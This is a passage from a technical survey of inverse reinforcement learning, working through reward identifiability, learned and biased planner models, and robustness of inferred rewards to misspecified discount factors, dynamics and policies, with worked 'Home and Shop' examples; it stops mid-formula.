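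*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the observer doesn't need to know the reward for any single action. It is enough to know an average reward in each state,

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,R(s,a) = g(s),$$

where $\mu$ gives the weight of each action and $g(s)$ is the known average. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one action, this is the usual anchor. The method, called GenPQR, first estimates the agent's choice probabilities and then solves a Bellman equation for $\mu$, with $\log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$ in place of the reward. If $Q^\mu$ is the resulting Q-function, the agent's reward is

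$$R(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,a') + g(s).$$

This helps when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, because DeepPQR, an earlier method, becomes unreliable with few examples of that action. This also works when there are infinitely many actions.

The average can come from data instead of a convention. For example, a hospital might have separate records of how patients did under standard care. If the recorded outcomes measure the same thing the doctors care about, they supply $g(s)$ and reveal the rest of the reward. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding a separate sample of outcomes produced a better inferred reward than anchor-based methods did from behavior alone. But if the doctors also care about something the records leave out, such as their own workload, the inferred reward will be wrong even though it fits their decisions perfectly.

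### Predictions that do not need the reward

A wrong anchor can go unnoticed, so an observer may prefer to ask only questions that can be answered without an anchor. Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a counterfactual, and they call it identified if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed in 2021 that a counterfactual can be identified even when the agent's reward is not. They gave examples of identified and unidentified counterfactuals in models of firms entering a market and of farmers choosing how to use land.

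*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses the logarithm of the policy in place of the true reward. Under the entropy planner, the two differ only by potential shaping, so the observer can use the logarithm to compare any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

With the logarithms calculated earlier for Home and Shop, always walking and then leaving has a return of −0.31 − 0.5 × 4.02 = −2.32, while always stopping has a return of −1.32. The first policy is worse by 1, as it is under the original rewards.

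The same method predicts what the agent will do if some of its options disappear. Suppose the Shop runs out of stock, so that leaving is the only option there. Walking is then worth −2.32 and stopping −1.32, so the agent should walk 27% of the time. The original agent does exactly this, and the observer can predict it without an anchor.

The method fails when the road becomes a dead end. Walking then has a value of −0.31 and stopping −1.32, so the predicted chance of walking is 73%, but the original agent walks 27% of the time. Like the shaped rewards in the earlier table, the logarithm of the policy can give wrong predictions when an action leads somewhere new. The observer therefore needs an anchor or more data to predict the effect of the dead end.

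Many practical uses of IRL don't need a unique reward. Google Maps has used IRL on data from 110 million trips to learn what travelers care about, including traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16–24%, and they know of no larger published real-world application of IRL. To recommend a route between two places on the same road network, a planner only has to rank the possible routes, and potential shaping does not change this ranking.

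### Other agents as part of the environment

In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, so it changes when any of them changes strategy. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park half the time and the south half the time, and a poacher chooses each area equally often. The poacher's reward may be 2 in an area without rangers and 0 in an area with them, or it may be 1 in either area regardless of where the rangers are. With $\beta = 1$, both rewards lead to the same behavior under this patrol. But if the rangers always patrol the north, a poacher with the first reward goes south 88% of the time, while one with the second goes south half the time.

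Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader chooses a strategy and a follower responds to it. They prove that in some of these games, a leader who always uses the same strategy can't learn enough about the follower's reward to be sure of acting well, no matter which strategy it is or how much data the leader has.

They therefore propose that the leader vary its strategy to learn how the follower responds. After $K$ rounds of their algorithm, the leader's loss from not knowing the follower's reward is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Varying the strategy also helped in a simulation of patrols against poachers. The algorithm assumes that the follower randomizes like the entropy planner, with a known weight on the entropy bonus. It also assumes that the follower responds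 to each new strategy according to its real preferences, but a poacher who realized that the rangers were experimenting might behave differently to mislead them.

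## Assumptions and data that pin down the planner

The agent that stops at Home but would buy at the Shop could be either a perfect planner that cares little about the purchase or a short-sighted one that wants it badly. To tell which is true, an observer needs evidence about how the agent plans elsewhere, or an assumption about how agents like it plan.

A task whose reward the observer already knows can provide such evidence. Suppose an experimenter pays the agent for its actions in a copy of Home and Shop, and the agent cares only about the money. Stopping pays 1 and walking pays nothing. In one version, buying pays 4 and leaving pays nothing. In the other, those last two payments are swapped.

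| Planner | If buying pays 4 | If leaving pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| rational | walks, buys | walks, leaves |
| greedy (short-sighted) | stops, would buy | stops, would leave |
| anti-rational | walks, leaves | walks, buys |
| indifferent | follows a fixed policy | follows the same policy |

An observer who knows what the agent would do at both places can tell these four planners apart. If the agent turns out to be greedy, its behavior in the original example is no evidence that it cares little about the purchase.

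This inference assumes that the agent plans in the original task as it does in the paid ones. A planner can be any function, so it could respond to money while ignoring every other reward. The inference also assumes that the agent wants the money. If the agent wanted to lose money, a perfect planner would behave as in the anti-rational row.

### Learning a planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn planners in this way in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that treats mistakes as random noise can't distinguish between these two explanations.

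The simulated agents moved through 14-by-14 grids with rewards in seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, with layers that imitate repeated Bellman updates. They trained it on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and policies. For another 1,000 tasks, they kept the planner fixed and adjusted the reward until the planner's output matched the agent's behavior.

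A second method used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agents' behavior. This starting point assumes that the agents are close to rational. Both methods also assume that an agent plans the same way in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks.

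The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would get by following the inferred reward, averaged over all types of agent.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| start near rationality, then learn both | 86.4% |
| learn both without that start | 2.6% |

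The last row shows the practical effect of the theorem that any reward fits any behavior. Accurate predictions did not show that the inferred reward was right. Without the rational starting point, the method recovered almost nothing of value but predicted behavior better. When the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality.

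The network was also a mediocre planner. For agents that planned perfectly, the method that learned from known rewards recovered 87% of the maximum reward, while an exact planning algorithm recovered 98%. The exact algorithm also did better on some biased agents, such as overconfident ones without noise, despite modeling them incorrectly. But the exact algorithm recovered only 9% when a perfect planner's choices had Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

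### From behavior directly to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this problem by not modeling the planner at all. Their training data pair examples of behavior with the true rewards of some states in the same task. A neural network $R_\theta$ takes the behavior $\tau$ and a state $s$ and learns to predict the reward by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_\theta(s,\tau) - R(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

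The best prediction is the average reward among tasks with that behavior, $\bar R(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid \tau]$. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network's predictions converge to this average. They also prove that a policy optimal for the predicted reward approaches the highest expected return achievable from the same behavior. The average is enough because returns are sums of rewards, so a policy's average return over several possible rewards equals its return under their average.

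Suppose the training data contain agents that stop at Home and would buy at the Shop. A share $q$ of them are short-sighted and get 4 for buying, while the others plan perfectly and get 1. All of them get 1 for stopping and nothing for walking or leaving. The average reward for buying is $1 + 3q$, so a helper should walk when

$$0.5(1+3q) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac13.$$

If half the agents are short-sighted, the helper walks for all of them. This gives the best average return, 1.25 instead of 1, but each perfect planner gets only 0.5 when it could have had 1. The method relies on the training data having the right proportion of each kind of agent, because it does not identify which kind it is helping.

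The theorem holds for any behavior, however irrational, but new behavior must come from the same distribution as the training data. It also requires a network flexible enough to represent the average reward, training that finds the best fit, and labeled states from everywhere the agent might go. If every predicted reward is within $\delta$ of the correct average, the resulting policy loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ over an infinite horizon.

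Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached toward the goal as a gesture, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 is the object's starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator, including adversarial IRL, scored 0 or less.

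In another test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The method still scored 0.93 on a task that only required reaching the goal, close to the 0.96 achieved with the true rewards, because it had learned from the labels that these demonstrators circle a point opposite their goal. If an arm circled its actual goal, a network trained only on these examples would probably infer a goal on the opposite side.

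These results took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states each, the score for circling demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for moving an object. When the labels missed places a policy might visit, training sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward.

On the grid problems of Shah and colleagues, a version of the method that takes a whole policy as input came close to the maximum reward for every type of agent. It did at least as well as their method of learning a planner from known rewards. The behavior therefore contained enough information to do better than the 2019 results, which suggests that those results were poor largely because it is hard to learn a planner and then invert it.

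### Modeling particular biases

For most human behavior, nobody has a list of true rewards to train on. An observer can instead specify the biases people are likely to have, and estimate the strength of those biases together with people's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a model of temptation in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value.

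Suppose $k = 1$, and someone is three steps from a donut store and four steps from a vegetarian cafe on the same road. The donut is worth 6 and the cafe meal is worth 10. At the start, their discounted values are $6/4 = 1.5$ for the donut and $10/5 = 2$ for the meal, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut's value is 6 and the meal's is only $10/2 = 5$, so the person goes in. With ordinary discounting, each further step of delay reduces both values by the same proportion, so the preference would never reverse.

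A "naive" agent doesn't expect this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a longer road that avoids the donut store. If the detour adds one step, the meal is worth $10/6 \approx 1.67$ when valued from the start, still more than the donut.

An observer who sees someone head for the cafe and end up with a donut can therefore learn something about both preferences. If the person is naive, has $k = 1$ and makes no random errors, the meal must be worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the donut. If it were worth less, the person would not have set off for the cafe, and if it were worth more, they would have walked past the donut store.

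Evans and colleagues let the utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting, amount of noise and type of agent vary, and used Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explained a few short walks. In one case, an agent chose donuts twice and took a detour to the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without temptation implied that the agent preferred donuts and had gone to the cafe by mistake.

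Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people agree with the model. Another experiment, in which people explained a single walk in their own words, gives better evidence. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the ones the model rated highest. For example, some thought an agent on the longer road was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. A few walks were not enough to rule out such explanations, and neither the model nor the people settled on just one.

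Evans and colleagues left the degenerate pairs out of this model's candidates. Every agent they consider tends to choose what seems better to it, except one so noisy that it moves at random, and that agent explains the walks badly. Rewards depend on where the agent eats, so it can't just want to follow the exact path it took.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

An agent's behavior can be more informative when the agent is biased, if the observer knows the bias. In the original Home and Shop, suppose the observer knows every reward except the one for stopping, which is either 1 or −1. Walking is worth 2 to a rational agent, so it walks in both cases and its choice doesn't reveal the reward. A short-sighted agent stops if the reward is 1 and walks if it is −1, so an observer who knows the agent is short-sighted can identify the reward from a single choice.

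The advantage depends on what is unknown. If the observer knows that stopping gives 1 but doesn't know whether buying gives 1 or 4, the rational agent's choice at Home shows which it is. A short-sighted agent stops in both cases, so its choice doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measure this by the mutual information between the reward and the policy,

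$$I(R;\pi) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi),$$

where $H$ is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before and after seeing the policy. They prove that in some environments a rational agent's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational planner reveals it completely. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational planner in certain environments with one state and two actions.

Chan and colleagues tested eight biases in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. With enough data, every bias except one that exaggerates losses relative to gains had some strength at which biased behavior revealed more about the reward than rational behavior did. This doesn't show that people's actual biases help, because the comparison used the best setting of each bias. Many of the extreme settings made inference harder.

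In a driving simulation, drivers had one of four possible rewards and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. Those who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, so an observer learned almost nothing about their rewards. Among those who planned three or five steps ahead, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The observer gained about half of the information needed to identify the reward from drivers who planned three steps ahead, and about 40% from those who planned five.

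Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. All of this depends on knowing the bias. Treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behavior.

### Agents that are still learning

People also act differently as they gain experience. Someone who has just started watching films may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

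One of their assumptions is that the learner's average regret per choice falls toward zero. The observer can then use a simple rule: predict a reward of 1 for whatever the learner chose last and 0 for everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret over $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most

$$1 + f(T).$$

For example, if the viewer loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 choices, a service that always recommends the last genre the viewer chose loses at most 101.

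This prediction is the same reward for doing whatever the agent does, and it is useful here because the learner's choices eventually become good. It contains no information about how much the learner likes the other options. Suppose thrillers have a reward of 1 and comedies have a reward of either 0 or 0.9. A viewer who always picks thrillers has no regret in either case. Any reward the observer predicts for comedies will be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases, and more data won't reduce the error.

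An assumption of vanishing regret rules out an anti-rational planner, whose regret would keep growing with every choice. It doesn't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because then no choice causes regret. The observer can learn more if the learner's choices converge to those of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known $\beta$. If the learner is choosing between comedies and thrillers, for example, the long-run share of comedies shows the difference between their rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who also knows the sum of all the rewards can eventually recover each one.

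### Favoring planners that work

An observer could also assume in advance that the agent is probably competent. The observer could score each planner by its average return over randomly chosen rewards and give higher-scoring planners a higher prior probability. In Home and Shop, let each of the four rewards be 1 or −1, with all 16 combinations equally likely, and let greedy and anti-greedy agents break ties at random.

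| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| rational | 0.75 |
| greedy | 0.625 |
| indifferent | 0 |
| anti-greedy | −0.625 |
| anti-rational | −0.75 |

If the prior probability is proportional to the exponential of 10 times the score, the rational planner is about 1,800 times as likely as an indifferent one and over three million times as likely as the anti-rational one. This prior therefore separates a reward from its opposite, which a simplicity prior leaves almost equally likely. But the rational planner is only 3.5 times as likely as the greedy one, so something else, such as a preference for simple rewards, has to rule out the greedy pair.

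A variant of the indifferent pair also remains possible. When every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so a planner can walk and buy then without being any less competent. If it plans perfectly for all other rewards, it has the same score as the rational planner, and it produces the agent's behavior when paired with a reward of zero. A simplicity prior might not exclude it, because the description of the real reward just moves into the planner.

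The observer can exclude this pair by requiring the agent to do well at the particular goal attributed to it. Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directedness does this, and one version covers the agent's beliefs too. According to this version, a policy $\pi$ has goal-directedness of at least $g$ if, for some utility function $U$ and beliefs $\zeta$, every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

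$$K(\pi') \ge K(U) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g.$$

Here $K$ is complexity, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the beliefs are from a standard simplicity prior $\zeta_0$.

This version still excludes the degenerate pairs when the agent is good at achieving a simple goal. The term for beliefs also excludes the explanation that the agent thinks any other action would lead to disaster. That belief would explain any behavior, but it is far from the simplicity prior.

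The definition is less helpful when the agent makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent stops at Home but would buy at the Shop. Three of the four possible policies do at least as well as the agent's if buying gives 4, but only two do if it gives 1. Kosoy's earlier formula, with all policies equally likely and both goals equally simple, therefore favors the lower reward by 1.5 to 1. The formula gives more weight to goals that the agent pursues well, so it tends to make a short-sighted agent look like a perfect planner that doesn't want much.

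### What people assume about each other

People often agree about what someone wants and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so this agreement can't come from behavior and a preference for simplicity alone. They conclude that people must share further assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

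Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Most people would conclude that smoking is at least partly a mistake by the smoker's own standards, because they assume a sincere wish to quit is better evidence of what the smoker wants than the smoking is. But saying "I want to quit" is also behavior, and an indifferent planner could produce it along with the smoking. An observer can learn from the statement only by assuming that people usually know and say what they want.

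The argument shows that people share some assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true. People may agree because they imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own planner as a model. This would work well when the other person is similar to them and badly otherwise.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a related problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has had. This principle allows for mistakes that his experience makes understandable.

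The requirement of good reasons excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. Karl has no reason to walk to the Shop and buy if he wants to avoid the purchase or has no desires at all. Charity counts against the greedy pair, since few people would want to walk and buy just because that is what they do.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose Karl stops at Home even though the Shop sells a medicine he needs. He has a good reason to stop if he doesn't care about the medicine, but charity suggests that he does want it and is short-sighted. The principles alone don't determine how much weight each should have.

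Lewis thought that such principles partly define what belief and desire are. If so, someone who says that Karl wants the opposite of everything he pursues is using the word "want" for something else, not offering a rival theory that fits the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann instead treat the principles as prior assumptions that an observer needs to reach a reasonable answer. Both accounts rule out the anti-rational pair, but on Lewis's view no hidden fact about Karl could make it true.

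### Which assumptions behavior can test

An observer can use behavior to test some assumptions about a planner after making others. Suppose the agent that stops at Home must be either a short-sighted agent that gets a reward of 4 for buying or a perfect planner that gets 1. The observer could open a stall at Home that sells the same goods. The short-sighted agent would always buy there, because 4 is more than the 1 it gets for stopping. The perfect planner would be indifferent between buying and stopping, so if the agent sometimes stopped, the observer could rule out short-sightedness. This test assumes that the stall changes neither the agent's planner nor its reward.

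No such test can establish that an agent tries to get what it wants instead of avoiding it. Known rewards seem to settle the matter only because somebody supplied the labels. If Schwarzer and colleagues had reversed the sign of every reward in their training data, the network could have fitted it just as well and would have inferred the opposite goals from the same behavior. In a simulation, the programmers know which labels are right because they wrote the rewards.

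Nobody has that kind of access to a person's reward, which is partly why Chan and colleagues used simulated agents. Researchers who asked people what they want, or inferred it from their choices, would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences" if they misunderstood the biases behind those answers or choices.

Researchers can still check whether different assumptions lead to the same conclusion. For example, they could estimate people's short-sightedness from paid tasks, use that estimate to predict which everyday choices are mistakes, and see whether people later regret those choices. Agreement would support the assumptions that people want the money and that regret signals a mistake. It would not persuade an observer who thought people try to lose money and express regret when satisfied, because that observer would expect the same results.

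## What happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Every method of recovering a reward from behavior relies on a behavioral model, and no model of a person is exactly right. In Home and Shop, the agent that has the original rewards but looks only one step ahead stops at Home. Suppose an observer knows that stopping brings 1 and walking brings 0, but wrongly assumes that the agent plans perfectly. A perfect planner would walk if buying were worth more than 2, so the observer concludes that buying is worth at most 2, when it is worth 4.

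The mistake can also be smaller. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and has a discount factor of $\gamma'$, which the observer assumes is 0.5. The log-odds of walking are $4\gamma' - 1$. The observer interprets them as $0.5v - 1$, where $v$ is the reward for buying, and infers $v = 8\gamma'$.

| Agent's discount factor | How often it walks | Inferred reward for buying |
|---|---|---|
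| 0.5 | 73% | 4 |
| 0.45 | 69% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2 |
| 0 | 27% | 0 |

Here, a 10% error in the discount factor leads to a 10% error in the reward. The observer might notice a large error. The agent's choices at the Shop show that buying is worth 4 more than leaving, so in the last row leaving would have a reward of −4. An observer who knew that leaving has a reward of 0 would find that no reward fits the behavior.

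But this observer already knows the rewards for walking and stopping. Researchers disagree about how much the inferred reward can change when the observer knows less.

### A definition of robustness

Let $f$ be the planner that the observer assumes and $g$ the agent's real planner. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $R_H$ that explains the behavior produced by the true reward $R^*$, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

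1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the observer's answer is good enough.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two rewards are equivalent, so the answer would also be good enough if the model were right.
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so the observer never sees behavior that the model rules out.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The second condition excludes models that work only because the agent's real planner happens to avoid their blind spots.

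Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The weaker requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), replaces equivalence with a limit on the rewards' STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

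### Which errors each planner tolerates

The table gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard planner. They assume that the observer has the right dynamics and discount factor.

| Assumed planner | The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if and only if | It ranks all policies correctly if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | the model is exactly right | never guaranteed, except in trivial environments |
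| Boltzmann-rational | the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | the agent is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| entropy | the agent acts as an entropy planner would under some reward with the same optimal policies | the agent is an entropy planner, with any weight on the bonus |

The result for the optimal planner has a short proof. An observer who assumes optimality infers that the actions the agent takes are the best ones. If this inference is always right, the agent always takes exactly the best actions, so the assumption of optimality was correct. Even Boltzmann noise ruined the inferences of the exact planning algorithm that Shah and colleagues tested.

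The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error. Suppose an agent with the original rewards takes the best action 60% of the time in every state, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that walking beats stopping by 0.41 and that buying beats leaving by 0.41. The true differences are 1 and 4. The inferred reward still makes walking and buying the best policy, but it ranks other policies incorrectly. Under the inferred reward, walking and then leaving is $0.5 \times 0.41 = 0.2$ worse than the best policy, and stopping is 0.41 worse, but under the true reward stopping is the better of the two.

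If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong only about $\beta$, every difference the observer infers is scaled by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This holds even if the true $\beta$ depends on the reward, for example because the agent takes more care when more is at stake.

This result assumes unlimited data. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback. In one of its tests, the model assumes $\beta = 5$ for comparisons, but the simulated labeler has $\beta = 0.01$. If the returns of two runs differed by 1, a labeler that noisy would prefer the better run only 50.25% of the time. It would take about 40,000 comparisons for that rate to be one standard error above chance.

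The one-step-ahead agent fails the weaker standard because its most common action at Home is to stop, which isn't the best action. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with foresight will therefore get the optimal policy wrong, however much data there is.

Confusing two of the standard planners can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the Shop sells ten products, each with a reward of 1.5, and the agent has to buy one. Walking is worth 0.75, so stopping is better. But an entropy planner with a weight of 1 gets a bonus for spreading its choices over the ten products, which raises the soft value of the Shop from 1.5 to 3.8, and the agent walks 71% of the time. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that walking is better.

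### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard planners is robust, by either criterion, to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. They thought that an almost correct discount factor would "presumably" lead to an almost correct ranking of policies.

Their 2024 paper shows that there is no such guarantee. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can exceed any number below 0.5. For comparison, the rewards of the agent that enjoys walking are about 0.46 from the original ones. The theorem applies to every planner whose behavior does not change under potential shaping, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A similar theorem for wrong dynamics covers planners whose behavior does not change under successor redistribution.

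In Home and Shop, suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.49. The observer knows none of the rewards. Every reward that fits the Boltzmann-rational behavior then has $h - 0.49v$ for walking, $h - 1$ for stopping, $v$ for buying and $v - 4$ for leaving. With the correct discount factor, these rewards make walking better than stopping by

$$(h - 0.49v + 0.5v) - (h - 1) = 1 + 0.01v.$$

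The true difference is 1. If the observer's method happens to pick $v = 4$, the estimated difference is 1.04, which is almost right. If it picks $v = -200$, the estimate is −1, and a helper would wrongly stop.

The error does not affect the helper's choice if the helper also plans with a discount factor of 0.49 on the same map. The term $0.01v$ then disappears, and the helper walks for any $v$. The error causes problems when somebody corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in a new environment.

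An error in the assumed dynamics can have a similar effect. If the observer thinks that a road open 50% of the time is open 51% of the time, large rewards of opposite sign for arriving and for finding the road blocked can cancel out in the observer's calculation but not in reality, as in the earlier example of the improved road.

An observer is unlikely to know a person's discount factor exactly. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary widely. Their theorems do not establish whether hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better than exponential discounting, causes the same problem.

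In the appendices of their long 2024 article, Skalse and Abate examine whether ruling out unrealistic rewards, such as −200 for buying something, would solve the problem. Assuming that the true reward is realistic doesn't help on its own, because every reward, however ordinary, leads to the same behavior as some very different one. A method that prefers moderate rewards doesn't provide a general guarantee either, since it will infer the wrong reward for any agent whose rewards are extreme.

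Restricting the rewards that the method considers can help, but the observer has to be sure that the true reward satisfies the restriction. If the true rewards all lie between −4 and 4 and the method considers only such rewards, $v$ must be between 0 and 4, and the error in the example is at most 0.04. If rewards can't depend on the next state, successor redistribution is impossible, and the theorem about wrong dynamics no longer applies. Allowing only one step in the whole environment to have a reward rules out potential shaping, but then the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal anyway.

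### Small errors in the policy

An observer has only an estimate of the agent's policy, and the model of the agent's planning may be slightly wrong in ways that no single parameter describes. Skalse and Abate allow for both errors by assuming that the observed policy is always within a small distance $\delta$ of the one the model predicts. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one if and only if the model maps any two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart to policies more than $\delta$ apart. Otherwise, an error of at most $\delta$ can make the policy for one reward look like the policy for a reward more than $\epsilon$ away.

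They prove that no continuous planner meets this condition for any $\epsilon$ below 1, however small $\delta$ is. The Boltzmann-rational and entropy planners are both continuous. Suppose all the rewards in Home and Shop are divided by 1,000. With $\beta = 1$, the agent now buys 50.1% of the time. With the opposite rewards, it would buy 49.9% of the time and act the same at Home. An error of 0.2 percentage points is therefore enough to confuse a reward with its opposite, which is a distance of 1 away.

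The example depends on an agent that is nearly indifferent between its actions. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't exclude such agents, and the theorem still holds if the possible rewards are all those of one fixed size. For example, rewards of −2 for walking, 0 for stopping and 4 for either action at the Shop are quite large, but they leave the agent completely indifferent. Adding 0.001 to the reward for buying then makes the agent prefer to buy, while subtracting 0.001 makes it prefer the other action at the Shop.

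To avoid the problem, an observer has to assume that the agent's preferences are strong once the effects of potential shaping and successor redistribution are removed. The original agent satisfies this assumption. If the estimated probability of walking is off by one percentage point, the inferred advantage of walking over stopping is between 0.95 and 1.05, instead of 1. With the same error at the Shop, the inferred difference between buying and leaving is between 3.5 and 4.8, instead of 4.

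### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of unknown numbers $\theta$, such as the value of a goal, and study an observer who picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the observer's model of the agent by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

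The paper's first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, a small error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred $\theta$. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there could be an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the observer's estimate of $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, actions and the reward parameter $\theta$ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher $\theta$ makes higher actions more rewarding. An agent with a $\theta$ near 0 behaves as the observer's model predicts, except that it greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions near 1. The range is so narrow that the agent's overall policy barely differs from the predicted one. But if the only demonstration comes from that range, the observer concludes that $\theta$ is near 1.

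Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The agent's bias has to match the exact actions in the data, and an agent this close to the model would rarely take those actions.

Their second theorem gives a condition that rules out these cases. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the inferred numbers and $\theta^*$ the true ones, and let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the agent's real policy and the policy the model predicts for $\theta^*$. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of $\theta$, with curvature of at least $c$, then

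$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

With unlimited data, the observer picks the $\theta$ that maximizes the average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, the log-likelihood at distance $d$ from this maximum is lower by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$. No model can predict the agent better than its real policy does, so the log-likelihood at the true $\theta^*$ is below the maximum by at most the KL divergence. If $d$ is the distance from $\theta^*$ to the maximum, $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ is therefore at most the divergence, which gives the bound.

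Roughly, the condition means that as $\theta$ rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues also found a simple maze that violates the condition, because going up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases. For an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma^*$ and a model that assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

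$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

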